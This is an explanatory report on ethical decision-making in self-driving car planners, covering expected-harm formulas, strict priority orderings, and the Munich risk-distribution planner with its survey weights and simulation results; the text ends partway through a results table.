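# How Self-Driving Cars Could Make Ethical Choices: Weighing Consequences, Learning from People, and Hybrids

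## Why a self-driving car has to make ethical choices

In a self-driving car, software does all the driving, at least on some roads and in some conditions. Companies such as Waymo already operate these cars as taxis in parts of Arizona and California. The software controls the car's path and speed, which affect how likely people in and around the car are to get hurt. Since about 2014, philosophers, engineers and psychologists have been studying how the software should choose a path when every option carries some risk to someone.

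Proposals for making these choices fall into three groups. A consequence-based approach ranks the car's possible paths by how much harm each is likely to cause. A learned approach ranks them with a model trained on people's judgments or driving. A hybrid approach combines fixed rules or harm calculations with learned parts, usually in layers.

### From sensors to steering

A self-driving car's software runs a loop many times a second. It uses data from cameras, lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and other instruments to work out where the car is and what surrounds it. It then predicts where each nearby vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian will be over the next few seconds. A part of the software called the planner generates possible trajectories, each made up of a path and the speed at each point along it. The planner scores the trajectories and passes the best-scoring one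 to a controller, which turns it into steering, braking and acceleration. The loop then repeats with new sensor data. *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (Poszler, 2024) places the difficult ethical decisions in the planning stage. Most of these decisions concern how the planner scores trajectories.

Suppose the car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road while a van approaches from the other direction. It can pass close to the cyclist, leave the cyclist more room by driving closer to the van, or stay behind and delay its passengers by half a minute. The planner can use prediction and physics to calculate a rough probability of collision for each trajectory. To rank the options, it also needs weights for the cyclist's danger, the passengers' danger and the delay, which prediction and physics don't provide.

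The three approaches are rival ways of filling that gap. A consequence-based planner multiplies the probability of each possible collision by the harm it would do, and compares the totals. A learned planner scores the options with a model that has seen how people pass cyclists, or which passes people preferred when asked. A hybrid planner might strike out every trajectory that leaves the cyclist less than some fixed gap, then calculate or learn its way through the rest. (In some learned systems one network goes straight from sensor data to a driving action, with no visible list of candidates. Training has then done the ranking in advance.)

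A scoring rule, however humane, can use only the information that the earlier steps provide, so it cannot account for an object the software has not detected. In May 2016, a Tesla running on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system rather than full self-driving, hit a white truck that its sensors had not detected, and the man in the car died.

### Why even a perfect car will sometimes crash

Goodall (2014) argued in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* that better engineering cannot put an end to crashes, even when a car works exactly as intended, with no broken sensors or faulty code. Someone therefore has to decide how a car should crash.

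The argument rests on the inevitable collision state, a concept from robotics that Fraichard and Asama introduced in *Inevitable collision states* (2004). A robot in such a state will eventually hit an obstacle, whatever trajectory it follows. The definition accounts for how both the robot and the obstacles move, so a car can be in such a state well before it touches anything. The simplest case is a car heading for a wall without enough distance left to stop. At speed *v* and constant deceleration *a*, it needs *v*²/2*a* to stop. With hard braking at 8 metres per second squared, this is about 12 metres at 50 km/h and about 48 metres at 100 km/h. Doubling the speed quadruples the distance, which is why the region of such states "grows quadratically with the speed", as *The region of inevitable collision* puts it in a discussion of motion planning.

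A planner can avoid hitting walls and parked cars by discarding every trajectory that passes through an inevitable collision state. Avoiding other road users is harder, because they can put the car into such a state. In Goodall's example, a self-driving car is waiting at a red light with queued vehicles on all sides when a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. Even with complete information about its surroundings and an instant reaction, the car has nowhere to go and can at best shift a little to soften the impact. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) gives an example in moving traffic, in which another vehicle swerves into the car's path so abruptly that all the car's future trajectories end in a collision.

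Researchers can search recorded drives for moments when a collision became unavoidable. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) frames this as a mathematical feasibility problem. The method represents every vehicle by three circles of equal radius, and two vehicles avoid each other as long as no circle of one overlaps a circle of the other. It takes the recorded movements of all the surrounding vehicles as given and checks whether the car could physically have driven any trajectory that stays clear of them. If not, the collision was unavoidable from that moment on.

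The test depends on hindsight, since the log records what everyone else went on to do, and the researcher can use it to determine whether each trajectory would have led to a collision. A planner on the road has only predictions, so it estimates a probability of collision for each trajectory, and whether a crash will happen at all may be quite uncertain.

Giving control back to a human in an emergency does not solve the problem either. Goodall cites American road-design guidance that allows a driver 200 to 400 metres at 100 km/h, or roughly 7 to 14 seconds, to take in an unusual situation and respond. He grants that these figures are for complicated manoeuvres and are at the high end, but many crashes leave only a second or two.

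### A choice made in advance

According to Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, an unavoidable crash raises an ethical question when the car has several options that put different people at risk. If the car at the red light has only one option, it has no ethical choice to make.

Human drivers face such situations too, and society mostly forgives what they do, because a driver who swerves by reflex has no time to think. A manufacturer doesn't have that excuse. In Goodall's example, a bus veers into a self-driving car's lane on a bridge, and the car's response follows from "logic developed and coded months or years ago". People at the company had time to consider what the car should do, ask others and test the result. They also decided for every car running that software, while a human driver decides only for one car on one occasion.

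A company that writes no ethical rule and has its cars simply brake in their lane has still set a policy about who gets hit. The US Department of Transportation said in 2016, in guidance that Poszler quotes, that programming with no ethical intent can still establish a decision rule with serious ethical consequences.

How much the designers foresee is less clear. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, pointed out that hundreds of engineers contribute to a complex machine, and that often no single person fully understands how the parts will interact in a new situation. This is even more true of a trained model, whose behaviour nobody wrote line by line. Its designers still made their choice in advance, by choosing the training data and the goal of the training before the car went on the road, though they may know less about what they chose.

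### Risk in ordinary driving

A self-driving car has to make ethical choices because it distributes risk among people whenever it moves. Dilemmas in which every option is certain to harm someone are rare, and some engineers think they get too much attention. Siegel and Pappas, whom Poszler quotes, see "bigger fish to fry", such as unreliable sensors. That is reasonable as a view about research priorities.

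A self-driving car's position within its lane affects who is exposed to danger. Moving half a metre away from a cyclist makes the cyclist safer but brings the car's passengers closer to oncoming traffic, and moving the other way does the reverse. No position is neutral, because each one divides the danger between them differently. Following distance also involves a trade-off, since a shorter gap saves a little time but raises the risk for the passengers and the people in front. In 2014 Google released a patent on adjusting a car's lane position to reduce its own exposure to risk. Poszler counts this among the designs that centre on the people inside, possibly putting vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, who have no vehicle body around them, in much greater danger. Each adjustment changes somebody's chance of injury only slightly, but over millions of trips these changes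 lead to actual injuries, and the scoring step influences who suffers them.

### Two theories and a trolley

Much of the debate uses terms from two moral theories. Consequentialism is the view that only an action's consequences make it right or wrong. In its best-known form, utilitarianism, the right action is the one that produces the greatest overall good. Writers on self-driving cars often take this to mean the fewest casualties.

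Deontology is the view that an action is right or wrong because of the kind of action it is, for example because it keeps or breaks a duty. A deontological car would follow rules such as obeying traffic law or sparing uninvolved bystanders, even when breaking one would reduce total harm.

In the trolley problem, the two conflict. In the case that the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967, the driver of a runaway tram can stay on course and kill five workers, or steer onto another track and kill one. Allen and colleagues opened their paper with this case and asked what a computer should do, with driverless trains in mind. In a later variant, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Wallach reports in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009) that most people would divert the trolley but few would push the man. A planner that only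 counted deaths would treat the two cases alike, because the numbers are the same.

Ethical dilemmas involving cars are easy to invent. For example, a car will hit an obstacle and kill its five passengers unless it swerves onto the pavement and kills a pedestrian. Such cases became the basis for surveys, most notably the Moral Machine, a website that collects the public's answers to them.

Nyholm, drawing on work with Jilles Smids, doubts that trolley cases can guide the design of real cars. They leave out most of the details that may matter in real traffic. They also set aside legal and moral responsibility, which is one of the main things people ask about after a crash. Most importantly for a car's planner, they stipulate the outcome of each option. A real planner never has certain outcomes to choose between. It chooses between, say, an estimated 2% chance of seriously injuring a cyclist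 and an estimated 5% chance of lightly injuring a passenger. In later work, Goodall also urged a move from trolley cases to the ethics of managing risk, but he still values them as stress tests, because a rule that gives a repugnant answer in a simple case needs another look.

### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid designs

Wallach and Colin Allen, who wrote *Moral Machines* together, sorted the ways of building ethics into a machine by where the ethical standard comes from. In a top-down design, people state the standard as a rule or theory, and engineers then build the machine to apply it. Wallach's examples include the Ten Commandments and the utilitarian maxim. In a bottom-up design, the machine learns the rules from experience, for instance by trying actions and receiving rewards for good ones. Hybrid designs combine the two.

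The consequence-based approach is top-down, the learned approach is bottom-up, and the hybrid approach is still called hybrid. These labels are a little rough. A consequence-based planner may get its injury probabilities from a model learned from crash data, but people still decide that injuries matter. Similarly, Poszler notes that many robots are hybrids in their general construction, with learned perception and programmed decision-making. This report classifies a design by where its ranking comes from.

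Wallach saw problems with both top-down and bottom-up designs. Following even the simple utilitarian instruction to maximise net benefit takes vast knowledge of the world and of human psychology, and a great deal of computation. He objected to bottom-up designs because the learning algorithms of 2009 could not match a young child, an objection that is much weaker today. He also recalled David Hume's warning against deriving an "ought" from an "is". That warning still applies, because even if a model perfectly reproduces how people drive, people may not drive as they should.

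### What the literature covers

The fullest survey of the field is *Applying ethical theories to the decision-making of self-driving vehicles*, by Poszler, Geisslinger and colleagues (2023). They searched four databases for work published up to July 2023 and got 884 hits, or 715 after removing duplicates. After screening these and following citations in both directions, they had 101 publications, which draw on seven kinds of ethical theory.

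| Kind of theory | What it contributes to a car's decisions |
|---|---|
| Deontology | Rules and constraints, such as traffic law |
| Virtue ethics | Traits such as carefulness or fairness, weighted by the vehicle's role (an ambulance may give traffic law less weight) |
| Consequentialism | A total cost to minimise, such as casualties or damage |
| Contractualism | Principles that people would agree to without knowing which road user they will be, such as protecting whoever is worst off |
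| Risk ethics | Ways to calculate, balance and limit risks |
| Descriptive ethics | The preferences that people express in surveys and experiments |
| Metaethics | Background questions, such as whether a single right framework exists |

Most of these publications do not discuss implementation. Poszler, whose thesis reprints the review, counts 71 that do not, 11 that sketch a conceptual model, and 19 that offer a concrete function or algorithm. The share that does not discuss implementation was between 71% and 82% from 2016 to 2021, and fell to 57% in 2022 and the first half of 2023.

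All 19 publications with a concrete algorithm combine two or more theories. People who had to produce a working score evidently found one theory too few, and the reviewers likewise conclude that hybrid combinations are necessary. They have a stake in that conclusion, since one of them, Geisslinger, had built one of the combined algorithms. None of the 71 publications without an algorithm count as combining theories, but this means little because the reviewers counted a combination only where a publication proposed a model or algorithm. They also left out publications that only debate whether cars should make ethical decisions, so their count cannot show how many scholars reject the idea.

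## Choosing the path with the least expected harm

The simplest consequence-based rule fits on one line. Goodall proposed it in 2014 as a "primitive" form of what a planner could minimise:

*f*(*X*) = Σ *s*(*x*) · P(*x* | *X*)

Here *X* is the set of outcomes that one trajectory could lead to, and *x* is one of those outcomes, such as a glancing blow to a parked car. P(*x* | *X*) is the probability of that outcome if the car takes the trajectory. The severity function, *s*, gives each outcome a number, which is higher for worse outcomes. The planner computes this sum for every trajectory and chooses the one with the lowest total.

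Listing the outcomes and estimating their probabilities is the hardest part technically. Goodall called the severity function the "most morally difficult component", because it has to put deaths, injuries and vehicle damage on one scale.

### The bus on the bridge

In an example Goodall adapted from the psychologist Gary Marcus, a bus veers into the car's lane on a bridge. The car has three options. It can steer left off the bridge (A), which guarantees a severe crash but involves nobody else. It can hit the bus head-on (B), a moderate crash for both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right (C). Option C avoids a crash if the bus driver corrects in time, but the bus has drifted so far that this is unlikely. If the driver doesn't, the two vehicles collide at the corner, which tends to injure people more than a full frontal impact does.

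Goodall gave no numbers for these options, so the ones below are invented. They are in arbitrary units of harm and based on a 10% chance that the bus corrects its course.

| Trajectory | Harm to the car's occupant | Harm to each person on the bus | Total with 1 person on the bus | Total with 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: off the bridge | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| B: head-on into the bus | 25 | 2 | 27 | 61 |
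| C: squeeze past | 50 (0 if the bus corrects) | 3 (0 if the bus corrects) | 47.7 | 93.6 |

The total for C with one person on the bus is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × (50 + 3) = 47.7. B has the lowest total, so the car hits the bus.

Small changes to the inputs change the answer. With 18 or more people on the bus, A has the least expected harm, and the car drives its occupant off the bridge. If the harm to each person on the bus were twice as high, nine people would be enough. With only one person on the bus, C has less expected harm than B once the chance of correction passes about 49%, and that chance is a guess about what another driver will do in the next second or so.

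The choice also depends on whose harm the planner counts. If it counts only harm to the car's occupant, the totals are 60, 25 and 45, and it chooses B however full the bus is. If it counts only harm to the people on the bus, it always chooses A, because A does them no harm.

The car probably can't see how many people are on the bus, so it has to use an average. Suppose the software assigns equal odds to the bus carrying only its driver and carrying 41 people. The average is 21, which brings B's total to 67, so the car chooses A. Half the time, the bus will have only its driver aboard, and the car will drive its occupant off a bridge to spare that one person a harm of 2.

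### From a sum to a working planner

Real crashes have far more than three or four possible outcomes. The bus could be a few centimetres further over or moving slightly faster, and each variation changes where and how hard the vehicles meet. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, define risk as expected severity, just as Goodall's formula does, but they replace the sum with an integral:

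*R* = ∫ *s*(*θ*, *v*ₑ, *v*ₒ) *p*(*z*) d*z*

The severity now depends on the angle *θ* between the two vehicles and on their speeds, *v*ₑ for the car and *v*ₒ for the other vehicle. *p*(*z*) is the probability density of each combination of position, angle and speed, and the integral covers every combination in which the vehicles touch.

To find those combinations, the method covers each vehicle with a row of overlapping circles. A front circle touching a rear circle means a rear-end collision, and a front circle touching a middle one means a side impact, so each pair can have its own severity function. When several pairs touch at once, the method averages their severities. The circles extend slightly beyond the bodywork, so the method overestimates the chance of a collision. The calculation is fast enough for a planner to use while the car is driving.

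The other vehicle's position is always somewhat uncertain, so even a path that should narrowly miss it carries some risk. A planner that minimises this risk therefore keeps its distance without needing a separate rule, and it leaves more room when a collision would be worse or the other vehicle is harder to predict.

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), by most of the same researchers, tested how a planner of this kind behaves depending on whose risk it counts. The planner ran through 683 simulated scenarios at junctions, at merges and on a highway. It minimised the car's own risk, the risk from the other road users' perspectives, or the average of the two, while also trying to keep to its route and speed. In one left turn at a T-junction, the car that counted only its own risk went ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the other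 two versions stopped and let the vehicle pass.

Compared with counting only the car's own risk, averaging raised that risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk for each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. Counting only the others' risk gave the worst overall result, because it greatly increased the car's risk without consistently making anyone else much safer. The other vehicles in the simulation never reacted to the car, and the researchers set by hand how well each could predict its movements. The results are therefore better evidence that the choice of whose risk to count matters than of how much it would matter on a real road. An average also doesn't reflect how the risk is distributed, so some planners, including Geisslinger's in Munich, add terms that do.

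### The case for adding up harm

The bridge calculation is sensitive to its inputs, but a reader who thinks 60 is too low for a fall off a bridge can change it and work out the new answer. A trained network has no single number like this to look up and change.

This openness may matter most after a crash. Goodall (2016), in *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?*, expected courts to ask why a self-driving car did what it did. California already required companies testing such cars to hand over the sensor data from the 30 seconds before any collision. With that data and the car's severity function, an investigator could recompute the totals and see which number determined the choice.

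Goodall cites the US Department of Transportation, which recommended spending $9.1 million to prevent one death and valued an hour of personal travel at $26.44. In the earlier example, staying behind the cyclist delays the car by half a minute. For one passenger, that delay costs about 22 cents, which is equivalent to a 1 in 41 million chance of a death. On these figures, and ignoring injuries, the car should overtake only if doing so adds less risk than that. Some people will think this gives the passenger's time too much weight and others too little, but they can argue about a specific number.

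The sum also gives an answer in every situation, including unforeseen ones, because some trajectory always has the lowest total (or ties for it). Fixed rules can leave a car stuck. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a car that finds an obstacle blocking its lane. If the car may never cross the lane boundaries, it stops and stays there. If crossing only adds a penalty to the total, the car can go around the obstacle when the next lane is clear.

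The same arithmetic works for everyday decisions. Goodall describes a 2014 Google patent in which a car calculates whether to change lanes to get a better view of a traffic light. The car assigns each possible result a probability and a positive or negative value. The better view is a benefit, and the small chance of a crash, perhaps because of a faulty sensor reading, is a drawback. The car changes lanes if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks by a reasonable margin.

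Calculating with probabilities also seems closer to how people experience danger. Tolksdorf and colleagues cite several studies in which risk measures that combine uncertainty and severity correlated with the risk people perceived.

Gerdes and Thornton also want the planner to use costs, but they doubt that one cost function can cover all of a car's ethics. They say a purely consequentialist design "seems infeasible", partly because the car would need to know so much about whatever it might hit, and partly because minimising harm can treat people unfairly.

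### Weighted sums and strict orderings

One of the two main ways to compare deaths, injuries and property damage is a weighted sum, which gives each harm a weight, say 1,000 for a death, 10 for an injury and 1 for a dented car, and adds up the harms. With these weights, eleven dented cars are worse than one injury. Other weights would change the number of cars, but enough dents would always outweigh an injury.

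A strict ordering, also called a lexicographic ordering because it works the way a dictionary orders words, forbids such trades. The planner compares trajectories on expected deaths first, on injuries only if they tie on deaths, and on property damage only if they tie on injuries as well.

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) adopted a partial ordering of this kind. It gave human life top priority and required cars to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to a person. Among people, it prohibited offsetting one victim against another, but it added that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". It is hard to say whether a car that leaves the bridge once the bus has 18 people on it is offsetting victims or following general programming to reduce injuries.

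For the first generation of ethical cars, Goodall also proposed combining the sum with widely agreed rules, such as preferring injury to death and property damage to injury. A numerical safety metric would decide only the cases the rules leave open, such as when two trajectories lead to similar injuries. He suggested the metric's designers could start from the value-of-life estimates used in medicine.

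A very large weight can imitate a strict ordering, but making it too large causes problems. Gerdes and Thornton explain why with the kind of cost function that engineers already use to keep a car on its path. The function multiplies the squared distance from the path by one weight and the change in steering angle by another, then adds the results. Raising the steering weight makes the car steer more gently and follow the path less closely. An engineer could add a term for collisions with pedestrians and give it a million times the steering weight, but weights that differ this much can make the optimisation unstable and produce extreme or rapidly changing commands. Gerdes and Thornton would rather instruct the car directly to avoid the collision, however sharply it has to steer.

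They propose their own order of priority, in which the car avoids hitting pedestrians and cyclists first, then other vehicles, then objects. They admit that this will sometimes do more total harm, since a minor injury to a pedestrian may cost society less than heavy property damage. But they expect such cases to be rare, and think people might accept them in return for cars that clearly put human life first.

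Goodall describes a harder case for any such ordering. A pedestrian suddenly appears in a two-lane tunnel, and the car cannot stop in time. If its software always puts pedestrians first, the car has to swerve, even into the path of an oncoming bus full of passengers.

Small probabilities also cause trouble. Suppose one trajectory carries a 10 in a million chance of a death and no other danger, while another carries a 9 in a million chance of a death and a 30% chance of breaking someone's leg. Under a strict ordering, the car takes the second trajectory. Under a weighted sum, it would do so only if one death counted for more than 300,000 broken legs.

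Strict orderings are also awkward for software that searches for the lowest score. *Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024) cites the economist Gérard Debreu's result that no single score can reproduce a strict ordering of two quantities when each can take any value. The reason is easier to see in a simpler case, where the chance of injury can be anything from 0 to 1 and the car either damages a fence or doesn't. At each chance of injury, damaging the fence must raise the score, which leaves a gap between the two scores. The gaps cannot overlap, because even the slightest increase in the chance of injury has to outrank the fence. Each gap therefore contains a fraction that no other gap contains, but there are more possible chances of injury than there are fractions, so no such score can exist.

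The planner in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) avoids this problem by ranking trajectories by which rules they keep. For example, if three rules are worth 4, 2 and 1 points, keeping the top one earns more than keeping both others. Among trajectories that keep the same rules, the planner prefers the one with the best average margin.

Penlington and colleagues instead measure how badly a trajectory breaks each rule. They combine these measurements in a weighted sum, and the weights of the less important rules shrink towards zero as the search goes on. For any two trajectories, the sum eventually gives the same ranking as the strict ordering, although in general no fixed set of weights does so for every pair.

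In simulations based on recorded Waymo data, they compared this method with an older one that optimises one rule at a time, starting with the highest priority. The two tied in 117 of 150 ordinary scenarios. In 15 versions of a scene where a vehicle cuts in and brakes for a traffic jam, the new method did better in 13, typically by moving into the free lane while the older one stayed behind the jam. But averaged over all 15, the new method did worse on the top rule, avoiding collisions.

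Neither kind of ranking is easy to set up. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that engineers have little guidance when tuning weights by hand, and that a strict ordering cannot treat two goals as equally important.

A designer could soften a strict ordering by treating small differences as ties. This would deal with the broken leg, but the designer would have to choose a threshold, and the ranking could be circular. Suppose trajectories P, Q and R have a 1, 2 and 3 in a million chance of causing a death, and a 3%, 2% and 1% chance of causing an injury, respectively. If a difference of one in a million in the risk of death counts as a tie but a larger one does not, Q ranks above P and R above Q because of their lower injury risks, but P ranks above R because of its lower risk of death. Each trajectory ranks below another, so the planner needs a further rule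 to choose between them.

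## Deciding who bears the risk

Adding up expected harm ignores how a trajectory divides that harm among people. A car that crashes less often overall could still shift risk from its passengers to cyclists and pedestrians, a possibility Hölzer (2025) raises in *Enter Technico*.

A planner from the Technical University of Munich (TUM) includes the division of risk in its score. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) first described the planner as a preprint and was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2023. The paper drew on the work of a European Commission expert group, which in 2020 had treated dilemmas as an extreme case of ordinary risk management and recommended handling them with shared ethical principles. Geisslinger's doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of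 Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), gives more detail and adds a survey and further tests.

### Predicting where everyone will be

The planner starts from a route along the middle of the lane. It describes each position by its distance along this route and its sideways distance from it. For a point two seconds ahead, it picks several sideways distances and several speeds, and joins each to the car's current motion with a smooth curve. Each pairing of a sideways curve with a speed curve makes one trajectory, so five of each would give 25. The car follows the chosen trajectory for a tenth of a second, then the planner starts again.

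A neural network called Wale-Net predicts how other road users will move. Its inputs are up to two seconds of a road user's past positions, the positions of others nearby and an image of the road layout. For each tenth of a second ahead, it outputs the most likely position and a two-dimensional bell curve around it, which is wider when the prediction is less certain. The probability of a collision at that moment is the share of the bell curve that lies over the space the car would occupy. To allow for the length of the other vehicle, the planner uses three bell curves, one each for the vehicle's front, middle and rear.

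These bell curves also cover places that a road user cannot reach, such as the far side of a barrier. Geisslinger concedes that this makes the planner underestimate the chance of a collision. The planner also assumes that the car has detected everyone and located them exactly, so it accounts only for uncertainty about what they will do next.

### Turning a speed change into harm

The planner's severity function estimates how badly a collision would injure each party. It first calculates how much the collision would change that party's speed. For two road users with masses *m*₁ and *m*₂, speeds *v*₁ and *v*₂, and an angle *α* between their directions of travel, the first one's speed changes by

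Δ*v*₁ = *m*₂ / (*m*₁ + *m*₂) · √(*v*₁² + *v*₂² − 2*v*₁*v*₂ cos *α*)

The square root is the speed of one road user relative to the other, and the fraction divides it between them so that the lighter one changes speed more. When a 1,500 kg car hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. If the same car hits a 15-tonne truck head-on, with both travelling at 50 km/h, the car's speed changes by 91 km/h and the truck's by 9 km/h.

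A second formula turns the speed change into a harm between 0 and 1:

*H* = 1 / (1 + exp(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*₂))

This is a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and rises towards 1 as the speed change grows. The team fitted its constants to the Crash Report Sampling System, a US government database of crashes. *H* is the probability that the collision causes a serious injury or worse, meaning level 3 or higher on the six-level Abbreviated Injury Scale. A separate curve for pedestrians and cyclists gives a higher harm for the same speed change. For people in vehicles, *c*₂ depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact.

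Several choices in this model are ethical. The team left out age, gender and property damage, and did not decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. They also corrected a bias in the data, in which impacts on the driver's side looked more harmful than those on the passenger's side simply because somebody always sits in the driver's seat. A planner that used the raw figures would have had reason to hit cars on the passenger's side, so the team made the two sides equal. The model still leaves out much that affects real injuries, such as how many people are in a vehicle.

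The risk, *R*, is the probability of a collision multiplied by *H*, and is roughly a road user's chance of a serious injury. The planner calculates *R* for every moment of a trajectory and keeps the highest value, because adding the values would count the same possible crash many times. A collision after 1.2 seconds and one after 1.3 seconds, for example, are hardly separate events. Each trajectory then has one risk for each road user, including the people in the car.

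### A limit on acceptable risk

Before comparing these risks, the planner sorts the trajectories into four levels. The lowest level contains trajectories that the car physically cannot drive, the second those that lead to a collision, the third those that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, and the highest those that are valid. The planner chooses from the highest non-empty level. If there are valid trajectories, it weighs risk against comfort and progress. Otherwise, it considers only risk.

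Geisslinger shows the effect of the limit with a car stuck behind a slow scooter on a country road, with trucks coming the other way. Without a limit, the car overtakes. The planner's score includes a penalty for driving below the target speed, so the slower the car goes, the more risk the planner accepts. With a limit of one in ten million, every overtaking trajectory is invalid and the car stays behind, even though the planner has no specific rule about overtaking. This works only if the planner looks far enough ahead. With a horizon of one second instead of two, the car can begin to overtake before the planner can calculate how risky that is.

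Geisslinger and colleagues do not say what the limit on risk should be. They argue that speed limits and rules on following distance already set one implicitly by trading some safety for faster traffic. They want a public debate about how much risk society will accept in exchange for mobility.

### Four ways to score the same risks

The risk part of the score combines four terms, each of which stands for an ethical principle.

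| Term | How the planner calculates it | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk, *A* | Sum of everyone's risks, divided by the number of road users, *n* | Keep the overall risk low, as utilitarians would |
| Inequality, *E* | Average difference in risk between two road users, over all pairs | Treat people equally |
| Worst harm, *M* | The largest *H* of any road user, whatever its probability, raised to a power *γ* of at least 1 | Give priority to the worst-off, after the philosopher John Rawls |
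| Responsibility | Each road user's risk times a share *r* between 0 and 1, added up | Count a risk for less if the person helped to create it |

With a weight *w* for each of the first three, the full formula is

*J* = *w*ₐ*A* + *w*ₑ*E* + *w*ₘ*M* − (*w*ₐ/*n*) Σ *r*ᵢ*R*ᵢ

and the planner prefers trajectories with a low *J*.

Suppose one trajectory gives three road users risks of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.10, while another gives each of them 0.05. Real risks are usually far smaller. The first trajectory has an average risk of 0.04. The differences between pairs of road users are 0, 0.09 and 0.09, so its inequality, the average of those differences, is 0.06. The second has an average risk of 0.05 and no inequality. A planner that minimizes only average risk chooses the first trajectory, which leaves one person with ten times the risk of the others. If the planner instead minimizes the sum of average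 risk and inequality, weighted equally, the totals are 0.10 and 0.05, and it chooses the second.

Equal weights can also lead the planner to raise one person's risk without making anyone safer, which philosophers call levelling down. Risks of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.05 have an average of about 0.037 and an inequality of about 0.027, which add up to 0.063. If the first person's risk rises to 0.05, the total falls to 0.05. With this formula, the planner can level down whoever has the lowest risk when the weight on inequality is more than half the weight on average risk.

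The worst-harm term depends only on how bad a crash would be, so it is usually much larger than the other two, which include the small probability of a crash. Raising it to the power *γ* shrinks it to a similar size. If *γ* were 10, for example, a harm of 0.5 would become about 0.001.

Geisslinger defends the mixture by showing that each of the first three terms makes strange choices when used alone.

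| Term used alone | Chooses | Rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | A 50% chance of harm 1.0 for one person and none for the other | A 50% chance of harm 0.6 for each |
| Inequality | Certain harm of 1.0 for both people | A 10% chance of harm 0.1 for one and none for the other |
| Worst harm | Certain harm of 0.6 for one person and 0.5 for the other | A 50% chance of harm 1.0 for each |

### Counting responsibility

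The responsibility term reduces how much a person's risk counts towards the average. If a cyclist's share *r* is 0.3, the planner counts 70% of the cyclist's risk.

A road user can get a share of responsibility in three ways. The first is by breaking traffic rules. To detect this, the planner works out each road user's reachable set, the area that person could physically and legally get to in the time available. If a collision would happen outside a cyclist's reachable set, the cyclist must have broken a rule to be there. Second, drivers get a small share because a heavy, fast vehicle brings more danger into traffic than a bicycle does. Finally, a driver may get a share for having had more room to avoid the crash, like someone who runs into the car in front.

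The team wants to count responsibility partly for fairness and partly for the incentives it creates. Pedestrians who know that a self-driving car will always stop might step out in front of it whenever they like, and the team hopes to discourage this. But the software cannot always tell who is to blame. A pedestrian who runs into the road may be careless or, as Geisslinger and colleagues note, fleeing an attacker. A driver who swerves may be avoiding a third vehicle that the self-driving car cannot see.

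Subtracting somebody's risk from the score is also dangerous, because too large a subtraction would make the car aim to put careless people in more danger. The team therefore keeps *r* below 1 and ties the term to the weight on average risk, so that each person's risk always counts for something. They say this ensures that the planner never tries to raise a responsible person's risk without any benefit. That is true if only average risk is considered, but the planner can still gain by levelling down, which means raising one person's risk just to make risks more equal. The less a person's risk counts towards the average, the smaller the weight on inequality needed to make this happen.

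### Choosing the weights

The paper leaves the weights open and uses equal ones for its tests. Geisslinger later ran an online survey to find better ones. Each of its nine questions described two unnamed people and two options, with a probability and a severity of harm for each person. The questions did not mention cars or include the participants in the scenarios. This design follows Rawls's idea that people judge more fairly when they do not know which position they will occupy.

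In one question, option A gives the first person an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and leaves the second person safe. Option B gives the first person a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the second a 20% chance of a harm of 1.0. The average risk is 0.24 either way, but inequality is higher in A (0.48 versus 0.08) and the worst harm is greater in B (1.0 versus 0.6). Someone who chooses A therefore gives more weight to the worst harm than to inequality. Each answer rules out some combinations of weights, and a computer search finds the combination that best fits a person's nine answers.

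Geisslinger kept 247 participants after removing those who had clicked through too quickly. Their mean weights were 0.53 for average risk, 0.35 for the worst harm and 0.12 for inequality. With these weights, the planner would level down only people whose share of responsibility is above about 0.55. For 81% of the participants, some combination of weights fitted all nine answers, compared with about 7% for random answers, so the three terms describe most of these people's judgments well.

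The averages are a less reliable guide to what the public wants. Geisslinger recruited participants mostly through social media. About 80% were men, and most were from Germany and in their twenties. They also disagreed widely, especially about the worst harm, and Geisslinger admits that averaging their views gives a compromise, not a consensus. In addition, the survey question above scores the worst harm without the power *γ*, so a weight of 0.35 means something different in a planner that uses *γ* to shrink this term.

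Poszler later proposed a broader decision model for hazardous situations and listed value-laden terms that still need technical definitions.

### Two thousand simulated scenarios

The team tested the planner in 2,000 traffic scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection for comparing planners. Some scenarios replay recorded traffic from Europe, the United States and China, and others were designed by hand to be dangerous. They compared it with a "selfish" planner, which minimises only the car's own risk, and a "standard" one, which does not include risk in its score.

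With equal weights, the new planner kept the car's highest risks about as low as the selfish planner did. It also greatly lowered the highest risks for everyone else, particularly vulnerable road users. The standard planner was the worst for everybody.

For the survey weights, Geisslinger also reports the total harm from all the simulated crashes, summing *H* over everyone involved. The table includes planners that use only one of the terms.

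| Planner | Harm to the car's occupants | Harm to all others | Part of this borne by vulnerable road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Inequality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
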